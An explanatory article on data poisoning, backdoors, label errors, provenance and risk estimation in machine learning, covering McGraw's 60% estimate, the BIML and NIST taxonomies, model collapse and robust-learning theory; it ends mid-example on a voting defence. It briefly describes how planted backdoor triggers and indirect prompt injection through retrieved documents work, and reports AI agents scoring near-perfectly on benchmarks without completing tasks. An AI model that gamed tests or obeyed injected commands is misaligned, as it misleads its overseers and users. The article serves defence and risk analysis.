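# Data-Related Security Risks in Machine Learning Systems: Poisoning, Provenance and Attribution

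## What counts as a data-related security risk

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data. Engineers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a model until it fits a set of examples, and the finished model then makes predictions or produces text about new cases. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the system without touching its code. A well-known estimate attributes 60% or more of the security risk in such a system to its data. The software security engineer Gary McGraw gave this estimate in *How to Secure Machine Learning*, a column in the trade publication Dark Reading. Nobody has measured the share, and anyone who tried would first have to decide which things count as data and which harms count as security failures.

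### From raw data to a loan decision

In *Training the Data Elephant in the AI Room* (2022), McGraw worked through the example of a bank that wants software to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The steps between the bank's records and a prediction are much the same in any such system. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning divided a generic system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs.

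Data first enter the system at collection. The bank draws on a data warehouse of past loans, which holds private facts about borrowers (salary, employment, race, gender) and confidential business facts such as the rate of return on each loan. It may also buy credit histories. Someone then labels each past loan "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the answer the model is to learn. Even this step requires choices, such as how to label a loan that the borrower paid off four months late.

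Engineers next assemble the dataset by choosing fields, converting dates and currencies, and dividing the records into a training set and a test set. Small decisions at this stage can cause a model to learn the wrong pattern. McGraw and colleagues imagine an image classifier whose dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photographs and whose cat pictures come mostly from Facebook. Such a model may learn to sort images by camera metadata instead of by the animals in them.

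After the algorithm produces a model, the bank evaluates it on the test loans. Wrong labels in the test set can make a bad model look good, and forged records in both the training and test sets may raise the model's score. Even a clean test set provides only limited assurance. McGraw, Bonett and colleagues pointed out in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) that good results on data that resemble the training data guarantee nothing about different data in production.

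The last point of entry is daily operation. In McGraw's example the model runs in the cloud and serves hundreds of branches. Each application becomes a query, and over the years the queries may cover millions of customers. The model's decisions also shape the next training set, because the bank observes repayment only on loans that it granted.

Training data are everything a model learns from, and operational data are everything a deployed system reads while in use. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more of both. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a vast body of mostly unlabelled text by predicting what comes next. Developers scrape much of that text from public websites, which strangers can edit or buy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology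 (NIST), names this scraping as a reason such models are vulnerable to poisoning.

Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model for use. It uses far smaller and more carefully made datasets: ideal answers written by people, people's comparisons between answers, and prompts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer. A single labelling contractor may supply a large part of such a dataset.

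During use, a retrieval system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The owner can therefore update the system's information without retraining the model. If the bank gave its loan officers an assistant that looks up lending rules, anyone able to edit the rules could change the assistant's answers the same day. An attacker could also plant a document that contains commands as well as false information. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive data and instructions through one channel, which lets an attacker hide commands in text that the system will retrieve. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

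### Poisoning, backdoors, wrong labels and supply chains

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data so that a system learns or does what the attacker wants. A fraudster might slip forged records of repaid loans into the bank's history so that the model learns to rate applicants with a certain profile as low risk. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attacks on training, but other researchers also use it for documents planted in a retrieval store. The wider sense is more useful for questions about data as a whole.

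A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The loan model might perform normally except that it approves every application naming one fictitious employer. Ordinary testing will miss this unless the test set includes that employer. To plant a backdoor through data and then use it, an attacker needs access to the training data and later to the live inputs. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant one, so finding a backdoor does not by itself prove that anyone tampered with the data.

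Label corruption occurs when training or test examples are labeled incorrectly, by accident or on purpose. For example, a clerk might mistakenly record a repaid loan as a default. NIST uses the term "label flipping" for attacks in which the attacker can change only the training labels.

The data supply chain consists of the sources, hosts, vendors and processing steps through which data reach a model. In the bank's case, other lenders might report payments to a credit bureau, the bureau might sell the payment histories, and a contractor might clean them. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what each handler did to them.

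Researchers measure the size of an attack by its poison rate, the fraction of the training data that an attacker has poisoned, or its poison count, the absolute number of poisoned items. Two hundred forged loans among 100,000 records give a poison rate of 0.2% and a poison count of 200. If the bank then adds 100,000 honest records, the rate halves but the count stays at 200, so adding honest data works as a defence only if the attack's success depends on the rate. The attack success rate is the fraction of trials in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs. If the model approves 90 of 100 applications that name the fictitious employer, the attack success rate is 90%.

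### Altered data, leaked data and accidents

An attacker who changes data breaches its integrity, and the system then behaves wrongly. If the attacker only learns the data, which is a breach of confidentiality, the loan model may still predict accurately even though criminals now have its applicants' salaries. In a 2019 article, McGraw and colleagues call these manipulation and extraction attacks, each of which can target the input, the training data or the model. Vassilev and colleagues add availability, meaning timely and reliable service for legitimate users, which poisoning can also damage.

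Training data can leak through a trained model even if no one steals a file. The model retains traces of its training examples, so someone who can only send it queries may still recover some of those examples or establish that a particular person's record was in the training set.

Defences against leaks do not protect against alteration. Sherman (2025) concluded in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, that ordinary measures such as encryption and access controls could handle many risks to AI data, but not poisoning, which requires filtering the data themselves. A forged loan record, for example, can arrive encrypted from an authorised supplier. Yet each kind of breach can make the other easier. The NIST taxonomy describes work in which poisoning the training set helped an attacker to infer confidential facts about that set.

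Much bad data is not the work of an attacker, and official documents disagree about whether to count it as a security risk. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) lists low-quality or biased data as a supply chain risk, but notes that it matches no NIST category because it is "not an intentional attack". *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, also covers unintentional errors and duplicates, as well as data drift, a change over time in the data that a deployed system receives. One of its examples is an upstream supplier who switches a field from miles to kilometres.

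Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both errors and attacks but treats them separately. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, high-risk systems should be resilient to errors and faults, and should also have measures against attacks such as data poisoning and confidentiality breaches. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes, either of which can affect the model, its inputs or its training data.

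It is practical to study accidents alongside attacks because intent is hard to tell from the data. The NSA guidance offers the rule of thumb that slow, gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. But McGraw and colleagues (2020) describe an attacker who patiently nudges a system that keeps learning during use, and under that rule the attack would look like drift. A false label also has the same effect on the algorithm whoever put it there. The difference is that an attacker picks the records that do the most damage, while accidents affect records regardless of the damage that results.

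Sources also differ on what "data" covers. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), lists training data as one component, separate from the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Sherman counts seven data components, including models, model weights (the learned numbers inside a model) and programming interfaces. McGraw and colleagues used a nearly as broad definition in 2020, putting model parameters and operational data under "raw data". Copying a model's weights is therefore data theft by Sherman's definition, whereas the New Zealand list would class it as theft of the model.

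### Risk as expected loss

These choices decide the size of the answer, as a little arithmetic shows. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, use the definition of the International Organization for Standardization: risk is the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and then to add up the results over all the ways in which a system can fail:

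R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first kind of failure occurs within a stated period, L₁ is the average loss if it does, and R is the total expected loss. The sum is correct even when failures tend to occur together, provided nobody counts the same loss twice. Suppose the bank's system can fail in four ways over a year. The figures are invented.

| Failure | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
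|---|---|---|---|
| Forged training records lead to bad loans | 1% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Applicants craft inputs that win approval | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Loan applications leak from the cloud service | 4% | $10 million | $400,000 |
| A software flaw shuts the service down | 15% | $2 million | $300,000 |

The total is $1 million. An analyst who counts only altered training data will put the data share at 20%. Also counting manipulated live inputs raises it to 30%, and including leaks raises it to 70%. A definition that includes leaks and live inputs will always give data a larger share, unless those risks are zero. McGraw's numbers depend just as much on the definition. In *How to Protect Sensitive Machine-Learning Training Data Without Borking It* (2022), he divided the data portion about nine to one between exposure of operational data and exposure of training data, which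 would leave training data with about 6% of the total.

The estimate also depends on whose losses go into the table. Tan and colleagues observe that research on software risk has mostly dealt with consequences for the organisation that develops the software. If the bank counts only its own fines and legal costs, it leaves out the harm to applicants whose details leaked and understates the damage. Losses also vary with how a system is used. In another of their examples, an image classifier's errors do far more harm when doctors use it to help diagnose skin cancer than when hobbyists use it to identify Lego bricks. Any percentage therefore applies to a particular system in a particular use, and a single figure for all of machine learning would average over very different cases.

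### Three questions called attribution

Suppose the loan model has approved a series of fraudulent applications, and forged records had reached the bank through a data broker. Three people might all say they are working on "attribution" while doing different jobs.

A risk analyst wants to know how much of the expected loss to assign to the data, and how much to the learning algorithm or the way the bank deployed the model. A model developer wants to know which training examples caused the behaviour and how much each one pushed the model towards approval, which is called training data attribution. An investigator wants to know which source or person tampered with the data, and provenance records are the natural place to look. The NSA guidance recommends keeping these records in a cryptographically signed, append-only database, partly because it helps to identify where maliciously modified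 data came from. Such a database can show who delivered an entry and when, but not whether the entry was true when it arrived.

Answering one of these questions may leave the others open. Delivery logs may show that the data came from the broker, even if nobody can tell which of the broker's records affected the model. The developer may trace the bad approvals to a batch of mislabelled loans and find that a faulty import script, rather than a person, was responsible. Neither finding would give the analyst a percentage, because the analyst is concerned with future failures and because the forged records did harm only after the bank's checks let them through. The same loss can count against the data, the checks or both, depending on how the analyst divides it.

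Several kinds of evidence help estimate the share of security risk that is data-related. Experts have judged the share as a whole, but most of the evidence covers only one part of the estimate. Theorists have worked out how much harm a given amount of corrupted data can do to a learning algorithm. In controlled experiments, researchers poison training data, corrupt labels or plant documents for a system to retrieve, then count how often an attempted attack works. Measurements of live data supply chains indicate who could attempt an attack, and incident records and practitioner surveys give some idea of how often anyone has. Forensic tracing tests whether investigators can connect a system's behaviour to particular data afterwards.

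## Expert estimates and lists of risks

The 60% estimate comes from one sentence in McGraw's 2020 column for Dark Reading. He attributed 60% or more of a system's security risk to the datasets used to train, test and eventually operate it, and the rest to the learning algorithm, the source code and other technical parts. He introduced the estimate as "my view" and offered no calculation or source.

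McGraw used the number to argue that security work should start with an architectural risk analysis, which searches a system's design for weaknesses. Reviewing source code is a natural first step with ordinary software, but it would miss most of the risk in a system whose risk lies mostly in its data. His advice would be nearly as sensible if data's true share of the risk were 40%.

### The 2022 revision

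In February 2022, McGraw wrote that the figure had surprised and concerned him when he began working on machine learning security in 2019, but that even this estimate "got things wrong". He gave no new percentage, but he now thought data mattered more, because a system in use may expose far more data than its developers handled in training. The bank's loan model, for example, might handle queries about millions of customers.

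The two columns also define "data" differently. In 2020 McGraw included the data a system operates on in the 60%. In 2022 he described the other 40% as including "online operations risks", which may or may not cover the same data. The difference affects how far the new argument should move the estimate. Suppose an analyst had assigned 60 units of risk to data and 40 to everything else, and 15 of the 40 came from data exposed during operation. Moving those 15 units to the data category would raise its share to 75%, although nothing about the system had changed. If the 60 units already included operational data, the share would rise only if the analyst had underestimated the exposure. Adding 20 newly recognised units, for example, would make it 80 out of 120, or 67%.

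McGraw also reported that "some analysts" attribute 95% of data exposure in machine learning to operation. He did not name the analysts but added that operational exposure deserves attention whatever the real breakdown. The 95% is a share of data exposure, not of all security risk, so it cannot replace the 60% or be multiplied by it to give a share of loss. Exposure concerns confidentiality and therefore excludes data poisoning. Even among leaks, the amount of data exposed is a poor measure of harm. A stolen data warehouse of salaries and repayment histories could do more damage than a much larger set of queries that each contain a few harmless fields.

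The same column recommended ways to protect data in operation, such as transforming the fields of a query so that the model receives only what it needs for a decision. McGraw named Protopia AI as a company developing this approach and disclosed that he was a technical adviser to it. This tie is a reason to want a source for the 95% figure, which favours the company's product, but it does not make the figure wrong.

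### Nine components and 78 risks

The January 2020 analysis by McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute is much more detailed than either column. They began with a diagram of a generic machine learning system, with nine components and arrows showing how information flows between them. Four of the components are processes, such as dataset assembly, and five are things or collections of things, such as the datasets themselves. The team then asked what could go wrong with each component, through an attack or poor engineering.

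The team labelled each risk with its component, a number and a short name, so "data:1:poisoning" is the first risk in the datasets component. They listed defences after each group of risks and added ten system-wide risks, such as a malicious insider, that arise between components or across several of them. They picked a top ten by considering the system as a whole.

An engineer is meant to map the generic diagram onto a particular system and then work through the list. McGraw and colleagues did the mapping for Google's neural translation system. Its raw data included Wikipedia articles and news sites, its datasets consisted of matching sentences in two languages, and its inputs were the sentences users wanted to translate. The analysis gives the engineer questions to ask, but it does not assign a probability or a loss to any of the 78 risks.

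McGraw and colleagues introduced the raw data component by writing that data are just as important to security as the learning algorithm and the technical details of deployment, then went "out on a limb" and called data the most important aspect. In their introduction to the learning algorithm, they wrote that it presents "far less of a security risk" than the data used to train, test and operate the system. Only the second passage implies a large gap, and they didn't quantify the difference in either.

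The labels do allow a count:

| Component | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | 13 | An attacker tampers with a public source |
| Dataset assembly | 8 | Converting text strips out its accents |
| Datasets | 7 | An attacker poisons the training set |
| Learning algorithm | 11 | An insider changes the training settings |
| Evaluation | 7 | The test set is too similar to the training set |
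| Inputs | 5 | A slightly altered image fools the model |
| Model | 5 | A reused model contains hidden behaviour |
| Inference algorithm | 5 | Confidence scores help an attacker to refine inputs |
| Outputs | 7 | An attacker alters a result on its way to the user |
| System-wide | 10 | Users trust the system too much |
| **Total** | **78** | |

The inference list has six entries, because two of them share the number 3. McGraw's slides for a February 2021 talk showed the same ten counts, so the list counts as five in the official total.

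The first three components are plainly about data and contain 28 of the 78 risks (36%). Adding the inputs to the deployed system brings the count to 33 (42%). The second count is closer to McGraw's 2020 definition, which included the data a system operates on.

Some risks outside those four components also concern data, such as a badly chosen test set, test data deliberately arranged to make the model look better than it is, upstream attacks on data that spoil the evaluation, a model that reveals its training records, and tampering with data as they travel between components. Counting these five as well gives 38 of 78, or 49%. Even adding all seven risks from outputs would bring the count to only 45, or 58%.

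The share is different in the top ten, where six entries refer to at least one risk in the three data components: poisoning, manipulation of a system that keeps learning, transfer attacks through a reused model, confidentiality, trustworthiness and the integrity of encoding. Counting all six gives a share of 60%. The share falls to 40% without manipulation and transfer, which also refer to other components, and rises to 70% if adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, are added to the six. McGraw did not derive his 60% from this list or from any of the other counts, and the match with six out of ten appears to be a coincidence.

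### Shostack's criticism

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling (the systematic search for what could go wrong in a design), reviewed the list in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but found many entries too general to tell apart. For example, raw data has separate entries for confidentiality and storage, but Shostack expected insecure storage to include loss of confidentiality and was unsure which problems belonged under which heading. General risks, such as an attacker tampering with inputs, also recur across components, which made the list feel redundant.

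He also objected that some entries describe what an attacker could do, some describe what could go wrong, and others describe the consequences. For example, legal trouble over copyrighted training data is an effect of collecting the wrong data, but it is a separate entry alongside the collection problems that might cause it. Some of the names are also odd, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with raw data.

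Shostack considered these usability problems, not fatal flaws. He suggested testing how well the document works for its intended readers, and saw it more as a library than a checklist. The problems are more serious for someone using the list to estimate risk as a percentage, because overlapping entries can lead them to count the same loss twice. For example, if forged loan records get in through poor storage, distort the training set and lead to biased decisions, that one event falls under at least three entries.

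The repetition has little effect on the data share. Feedback loops appear under raw data, inputs and outputs. Attacks on a system that keeps learning appear under datasets, the learning algorithm and inference. Insecure storage, encoding integrity and the difficulty of understanding a model each appear twice. Merging these repeats leaves 71 risks. The three data components hold 24 to 26 of them, or 34% to 37%, depending on where each merged risk is placed.

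The share depends more on the choice of total. Shostack described the 78 risks and the ten system-wide ones as separate lists, but the labels add up to 78 only if the ten are included. Excluding those ten leaves 68 risks that belong to a component. The three data components account for 41% of these, or 49% if inputs are also counted.

### Language models and the vendor's black box

On 24 January 2024 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published a second analysis, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. According to the institute's *BIML Results* page, the analysis adapts the earlier list to language models and contains 81 risks, ten of which the institute considers the most important. In a summary reproduced on the blog jmason.ie, the institute named 23 risks inside "black box" foundation models as the biggest challenge. Foundation models are large general-purpose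 models that other companies build products on, usually without being able to see how the developer made them.

In an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, McGraw said that the box contains pretraining, post-training and the standing instructions the vendor writes to shape the model's conversations. A customer rarely knows which websites the vendor scraped or what it did to clean the data.

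The 23 risks make up 28% of the 81, so Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) attributed more than a quarter of the risks to this lack of visibility. The 28% groups risks by who controls them, so it is not comparable to the 36% from 2020, which is the share of risks related to data. The vendor's hidden decisions cover the model's design as well as its data, and a company that builds on the model also brings its own data, which fall outside what the vendor hides.

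McGraw wants governments to make vendors disclose what went into a model, much as food companies list ingredients on a can. When Farrow asked whether labelling the sources would help, McGraw answered that it would give some idea of what the model had become but would not explain how it works.

### Recursive pollution

The institute ranked recursive pollution first among the 81 risks. Duo's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'* describes it as a loop in which a language model's bad output enters the training data of the same model or another one, which then produces more bad output. McGraw compares it to the howl of a guitar held too close to its amplifier. The 2020 list already included the idea as "looping". McGraw and colleagues repeated a story that Google Translate, in its early days, had learned from web pages it had translated itself.

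Nicolas Papernot and his co-authors tested an extreme version of the loop in a 2024 *Nature* paper. As Popular Science reported, they trained a language model on text written by people, then trained nine more generations, each on text from the model before it. Quality fell over the generations. Given a paragraph about church architecture, the last model kept repeating a phrase about jackrabbits. In the University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to 'model collapse,' researchers warn*, Papernot explained that each new model overrepresents common things and underrepresents rare ones, and that these errors build up.

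A simple calculation shows how rare material disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 1,000, and a model reproduces facts exactly as often as it saw them. If the next training set consists of 1,000 documents drawn from that model, the probability that none of them contains the fact is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of losing the fact in a single generation is thus 37%. Once it is lost, a model trained only on the previous model's output cannot recover it, but the fact can return if developers add human text to each new training set.

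The *Nature* experiment supports a narrower conclusion than McGraw's warning might suggest. Each model in it learned from the previous model's output, whereas on the real web synthetic text accumulates alongside existing human text. Many developers also train on model output deliberately because it is cheap. Whether this improves the new model depends on how they select the output and how much human text they keep. This feedback loop could plausibly make models worse, but the experiment does not show how much worse a model trained on a mixture of human and synthetic text would be.

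The institute ranks recursive pollution as the top risk for language models. Recursive pollution can happen without an attacker, so it would usually fall outside the NIST taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, which covers only attacks.

### The NIST taxonomy

In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues first divide systems into predictive ones, such as the loan model, and generative ones, such as chatbots. They then classify each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main goals are to breach a system's availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model may do.

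The index of attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' report has 16 entries for predictive systems and 20 for generative ones, not counting headings. Any count from it is provisional, because NIST acknowledged in June 2025 an error on the page where the index begins.

Six of the 16 predictive entries (38%) concern poisoned training data. Among the 20 generative entries, the share that concerns data depends heavily on what counts as data. Five (25%) concern poisoning, including backdoors. Another seven concern prompt injection, three through material that the system reads and four through the user's own prompt. If all of that text counts as operational data, 12 of the 20 entries (60%) concern data.

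That figure matches McGraw's only because the index lists an attack under every goal it can serve. Indirect prompt injection, for example, has three entries. The 20 entries cover 13 different attacks, of which three are kinds of poisoning and two are kinds of prompt injection. Counting each attack once therefore gives a data share of 38%. The repetition helps a reader looking up ways to disrupt a service, but it would distort any estimate of risk.

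The NIST taxonomy gives some indication of likelihood because it lists the access each attack requires. Anyone who can use a system can send it queries, but far fewer people can change its source code. Vassilev and colleagues judge that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over training. But they also cite work showing that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models. Both can be true because a bank's private loan records are much harder to reach than a public website.

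Other experts doubt that attackers will bother to attack machine learning systems when ordinary methods are available. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading in 2024 that there were "a whole lot of easier ways" for such attackers to get what they want, such as impersonating someone to deceive a company's engineers. If he is right, an attack can be well known and technically feasible but add little to the expected loss.

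### What a count measures

The number of entries on a list reflects how much thought its compilers gave to a subject and how finely they divided it. McGraw and colleagues said they wrote their analysis mostly to organise their own thinking. Vassilev and colleagues aimed to cover the most widely studied attacks that currently work, drawing on a literature of more than 11,000 papers since 2021. Popular research topics tend to acquire more named variants, whether or not criminals use them. McGraw and colleagues said that adversarial examples had attracted so much attention that people overlooked other risks.

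To turn a count into a share of risk, an analyst would have to weight each entry by its expected loss. It is possible to work out what weights the 60% estimate would need. With 33 data risks and 45 others, and an average data risk w times as costly as an average risk of another kind, the data share is

33w / (33w + 45)

This equals 60% when w is about 2.0, or about 2.7 if only the 28 risks in the three data components count as data risks. McGraw's estimate therefore implies that the average data risk on his institute's list carries two to three times the expected loss of the average other risk. That is quite possible, but it could also be far off, since a single severe risk might outweigh dozens of minor ones and nobody has estimated the losses.

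McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning has since become more sceptical about measurement in general. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that no benchmark can establish whether an AI system is secure, and compares the field to software security in 1998. It cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent tests of AI agents without completing any task. Fortune (2026) likewise described the basic question of what it means to measure an AI system's security as unsettled.

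The institute thinks AI security may follow software security, which came to rely on standards for how companies build their products. Such standards could show whether a company checks its data sources, but not how much of its remaining risk comes from data. McGraw (2026), in the abstract of a talk also titled *No Security Meter for AI*, recommended cleaning up training data and adopting good assurance processes in the meantime.

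Researchers at MIT maintain a database of more than 1,700 AI risks from 65 frameworks, and in a separate project they asked 272 experts to rank AI risks by severity. A ranking doesn't show how much more severe one risk is than another, so dividing the total risk among individual risks would require structured expert elicitation, in which experts estimate probability and loss separately.

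## What theory says about learning from corrupted data

Statisticians worked on corrupted data long before anyone attacked a machine learning system. Robust statistics, the field that designs estimates to withstand bad data, dates from the 1960s. Its basic model describes the corruption with a single number: ε, the fraction of the data that an adversary controls. In Huber's contamination model, as *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) defines it, every data point is an independent draw from the mixture

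(1 − ε)D + εN

In Huber's model, D is the true distribution and N can be any distribution, including the most harmful one an adversary can devise. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) uses a harsher model called strong contamination, in which the adversary sees the honest sample and then changes a fraction ε of it. Huber's model fits a stranger who posts web pages for a crawler to collect, because that attacker can only add data. A contractor who handles the whole dataset can also remove honest records, so strong contamination is the better fit.

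### The mean and the median

Suppose a bank wants the typical value of some quantity in its records, and the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forger controls 1% of the records and sets them all to 1,000. The mean becomes

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

which is 10 standard deviations from the truth. Setting the forged values to 10,000 would move it by 100. There is no limit to the damage, and *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that a single record, if it is far enough away, can ruin the mean.

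The median is the value with half the data on either side, so a forged record on the right shifts it by the same amount however far out the record lies. If 1% of the records are forged and Φ(m) is the fraction of honest values below m, the new median solves 0.99 × Φ(m) = 0.5, which gives m ≈ 0.013. Under strong contamination, the forger could also delete honest records from the left, but the median would still move by only about 0.025.

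The same forged records therefore cause a large error under one algorithm and a small one under the other. An analyst could correctly blame the error of 10 on the data, because it would vanish if the records were genuine, or on the algorithm, because almost all of it would vanish if the bank switched to the median. So nobody can work out the data's share of the risk by looking at the data alone. However, on clean normal data, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision.

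Collecting more data removes only part of the error. In *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, the median's error has one term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, and another proportional to the corrupted fraction. With a million records, the sampling error is about 0.001, while the forger's contribution is still 0.013. According to *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024), the best achievable error in the long run depends only on the contamination rate for many well-behaved distributions. Extra honest records therefore help only if they lower that rate.

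The problem is harder when training a model, which requires estimating many quantities at once. If the bank took a separate median for each of 10,000 quantities, the forger could shift every median by 0.013, and the combined distance from the truth would be 0.013 × √10,000 = 1.3. Researchers have only in the last decade found fast algorithms that keep the error close to the theoretical minimum in high dimensions. These algorithms rely on assumptions about the shape of the honest data. When honest data contain extreme values, forged outliers are harder to tell from rare but genuine cases.

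### Random label errors

Learning theorists ask a similar question about prediction rules. Their standard framework is called "probably approximately correct" learning. In it, an algorithm succeeds if it has a high probability of finding a rule whose error on new cases is below a chosen target. Below, t is the target error and η is the fraction of corrupted examples.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections. Inspectors occasionally mislabel a traveller, either by missing a smuggler's stash or by wrongly accusing an ordinary traveller. They assumed that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and that η is below one half. They proved that, given enough examples, the official can learn by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them.

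The proof rests on a short calculation. A rule with true error d disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total probability is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at rate η. Any rule that misses the target disagrees at a rate of at least η + t(1 − 2η). The correct rule therefore still disagrees least on average, but noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so learning requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples.

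| Wrong labels | Correct rule disagrees | Rule with 10% error disagrees | Data requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 1× |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 2.8× |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 25× |
| 45% | 45% | 46% | 100× |

A bank with plenty of loan records could learn an accurate rule even if a careless clerk had mislabelled a fifth of them. If the clerk had mislabelled half of them, the labels would contain no information and no amount of data would be enough.

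The result assumes that the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, although Angluin and Laird note that it extends to infinite classes that are not too flexible. The learner must also be able to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, and they showed that this search can be intractable even for very simple rules. The examples themselves must be genuine, with errors only in the labels.

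Independence matters most. Angluin and Laird give an example of what happens when the error rate varies from case to case. Suppose that every borrower repays, that 10% of borrowers are self-employed, and that clerks mislabel 60% of the self-employed and 48% of everyone else. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A false rule, that the self-employed default and everyone else repays, disagrees with only 47.2%. The learner will choose the false rule however many records it is given, even though fewer than half the labels are wrong overall. Real labelling mistakes also tend to cluster on confusing cases, so the reassuring figures in the table do not automatically apply to them.

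### An adversary who picks the cases

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) broadly distinguishes benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. The classic adversarial model is malicious noise, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. With probability η, an adversary replaces the next example with any case and label it chooses. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of cases and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

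In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can reliably reach a target error t once the rate of malicious errors is t/(1 + t) or more. For a target of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%. With random label errors, the same target is reachable at any rate below 50%.

They constructed two possible worlds that produce identical data. In a simplified version for the bank, 500 of 10,000 honest loan records belong to seasonal workers, all of whom repaid. A forger adds 500 records of seasonal workers who defaulted. The bank now has 10,500 records, of which 4.8% are forged, and its seasonal workers are split evenly between repayment and default. It would have exactly the same records if seasonal workers always defaulted and the forger had invented the repayments. Whatever the bank's model predicts for seasonal workers, who make up 5% of honest applicants, it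 will be wrong in one of the two worlds. Even ten million records in the same proportions would not show the bank which world it is in.

This worst-case limit holds for every algorithm, with any amount of data and computing time. It assumes that the honest cases may follow any distribution, so the adversary can exploit one in which all the cases that the competing rules disagree on are of a single type. The class of possible rules must also contain two rules that agree on some positive and some negative cases, and each must label as positive some case that the other labels as negative. Almost any useful class meets that condition. A bank with outside information, such as a national survey of seasonal workers, could avoid this limit because it would no longer depend on the corrupted records.

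*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) suggests that Kearns and Li's adversary does so much damage because it chooses which cases to put into the data, rather than through malice alone. The paper shows that if chance decides which examples an adversary may touch, and the adversary may only flip their labels or leave them alone, then choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements needs no more data than under purely random flips. Among the cases a bad rule gets wrong, at least a fraction 1 − η of the labels stay correct on average, so the correct rule keeps a lead of at least t(1 − 2η).

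Choosing which existing records to corrupt is just as effective. If 1,000 of 100,000 honest records belong to seasonal workers, a corrupt employee can turn that group's majority from repayment to default by flipping 501 labels, about 0.5% of the total. A model that follows the majority will then be wrong for 1% of applicants. This error is twice the corrupted fraction, which is also the general limit when an adversary can choose which records to change and the model must give a fixed answer for each case.

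Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, found that models that may answer at random can achieve lower error than fixed rules. Under malicious noise, the lowest error that a fixed rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η), and Blanc's randomised algorithm halves it with a reasonable amount of data. In the first bank example, a model that randomly predicted repayment for seasonal workers half the time would have an expected error of 2.5% in either world, instead of risking 5%. It still could not determine whether seasonal workers repay.

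These limits are fairly mild for average accuracy. If an adversary controls 1% of the examples, a good algorithm with enough data can keep the error to about 1%. But the attack would still succeed if that 1% consisted of the applications the adversary planned to submit.

### Voting across separate subsets

The limits so far describe what no algorithm can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, worked from the other direction and designed a defence that comes with a guarantee for each individual prediction. It has three steps:

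1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k subsets, using only the content of that example.
2. Engineers train a separate model on each subset.
3. Every model votes on each new case, and the most popular answer wins.

An inserted example goes into only one subset, so it can change at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two votes.

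Suppose the bank divides 100,000 loan records among 250 models, and on a certain application 170 vote to approve and 80 to reject. Inserting or removing a record affects only one subset, so it can switch at most one vote. After 45 switches the vote would be tied at 125 each, so the decision is safe against 45 inserted or removed records if the bank's tie-breaking rule favours approval, and against 44 if it does not. Altering a record can affect two subsets, because the formula may send the new version to a different one, so the decision is safe against only about 22 altered records.

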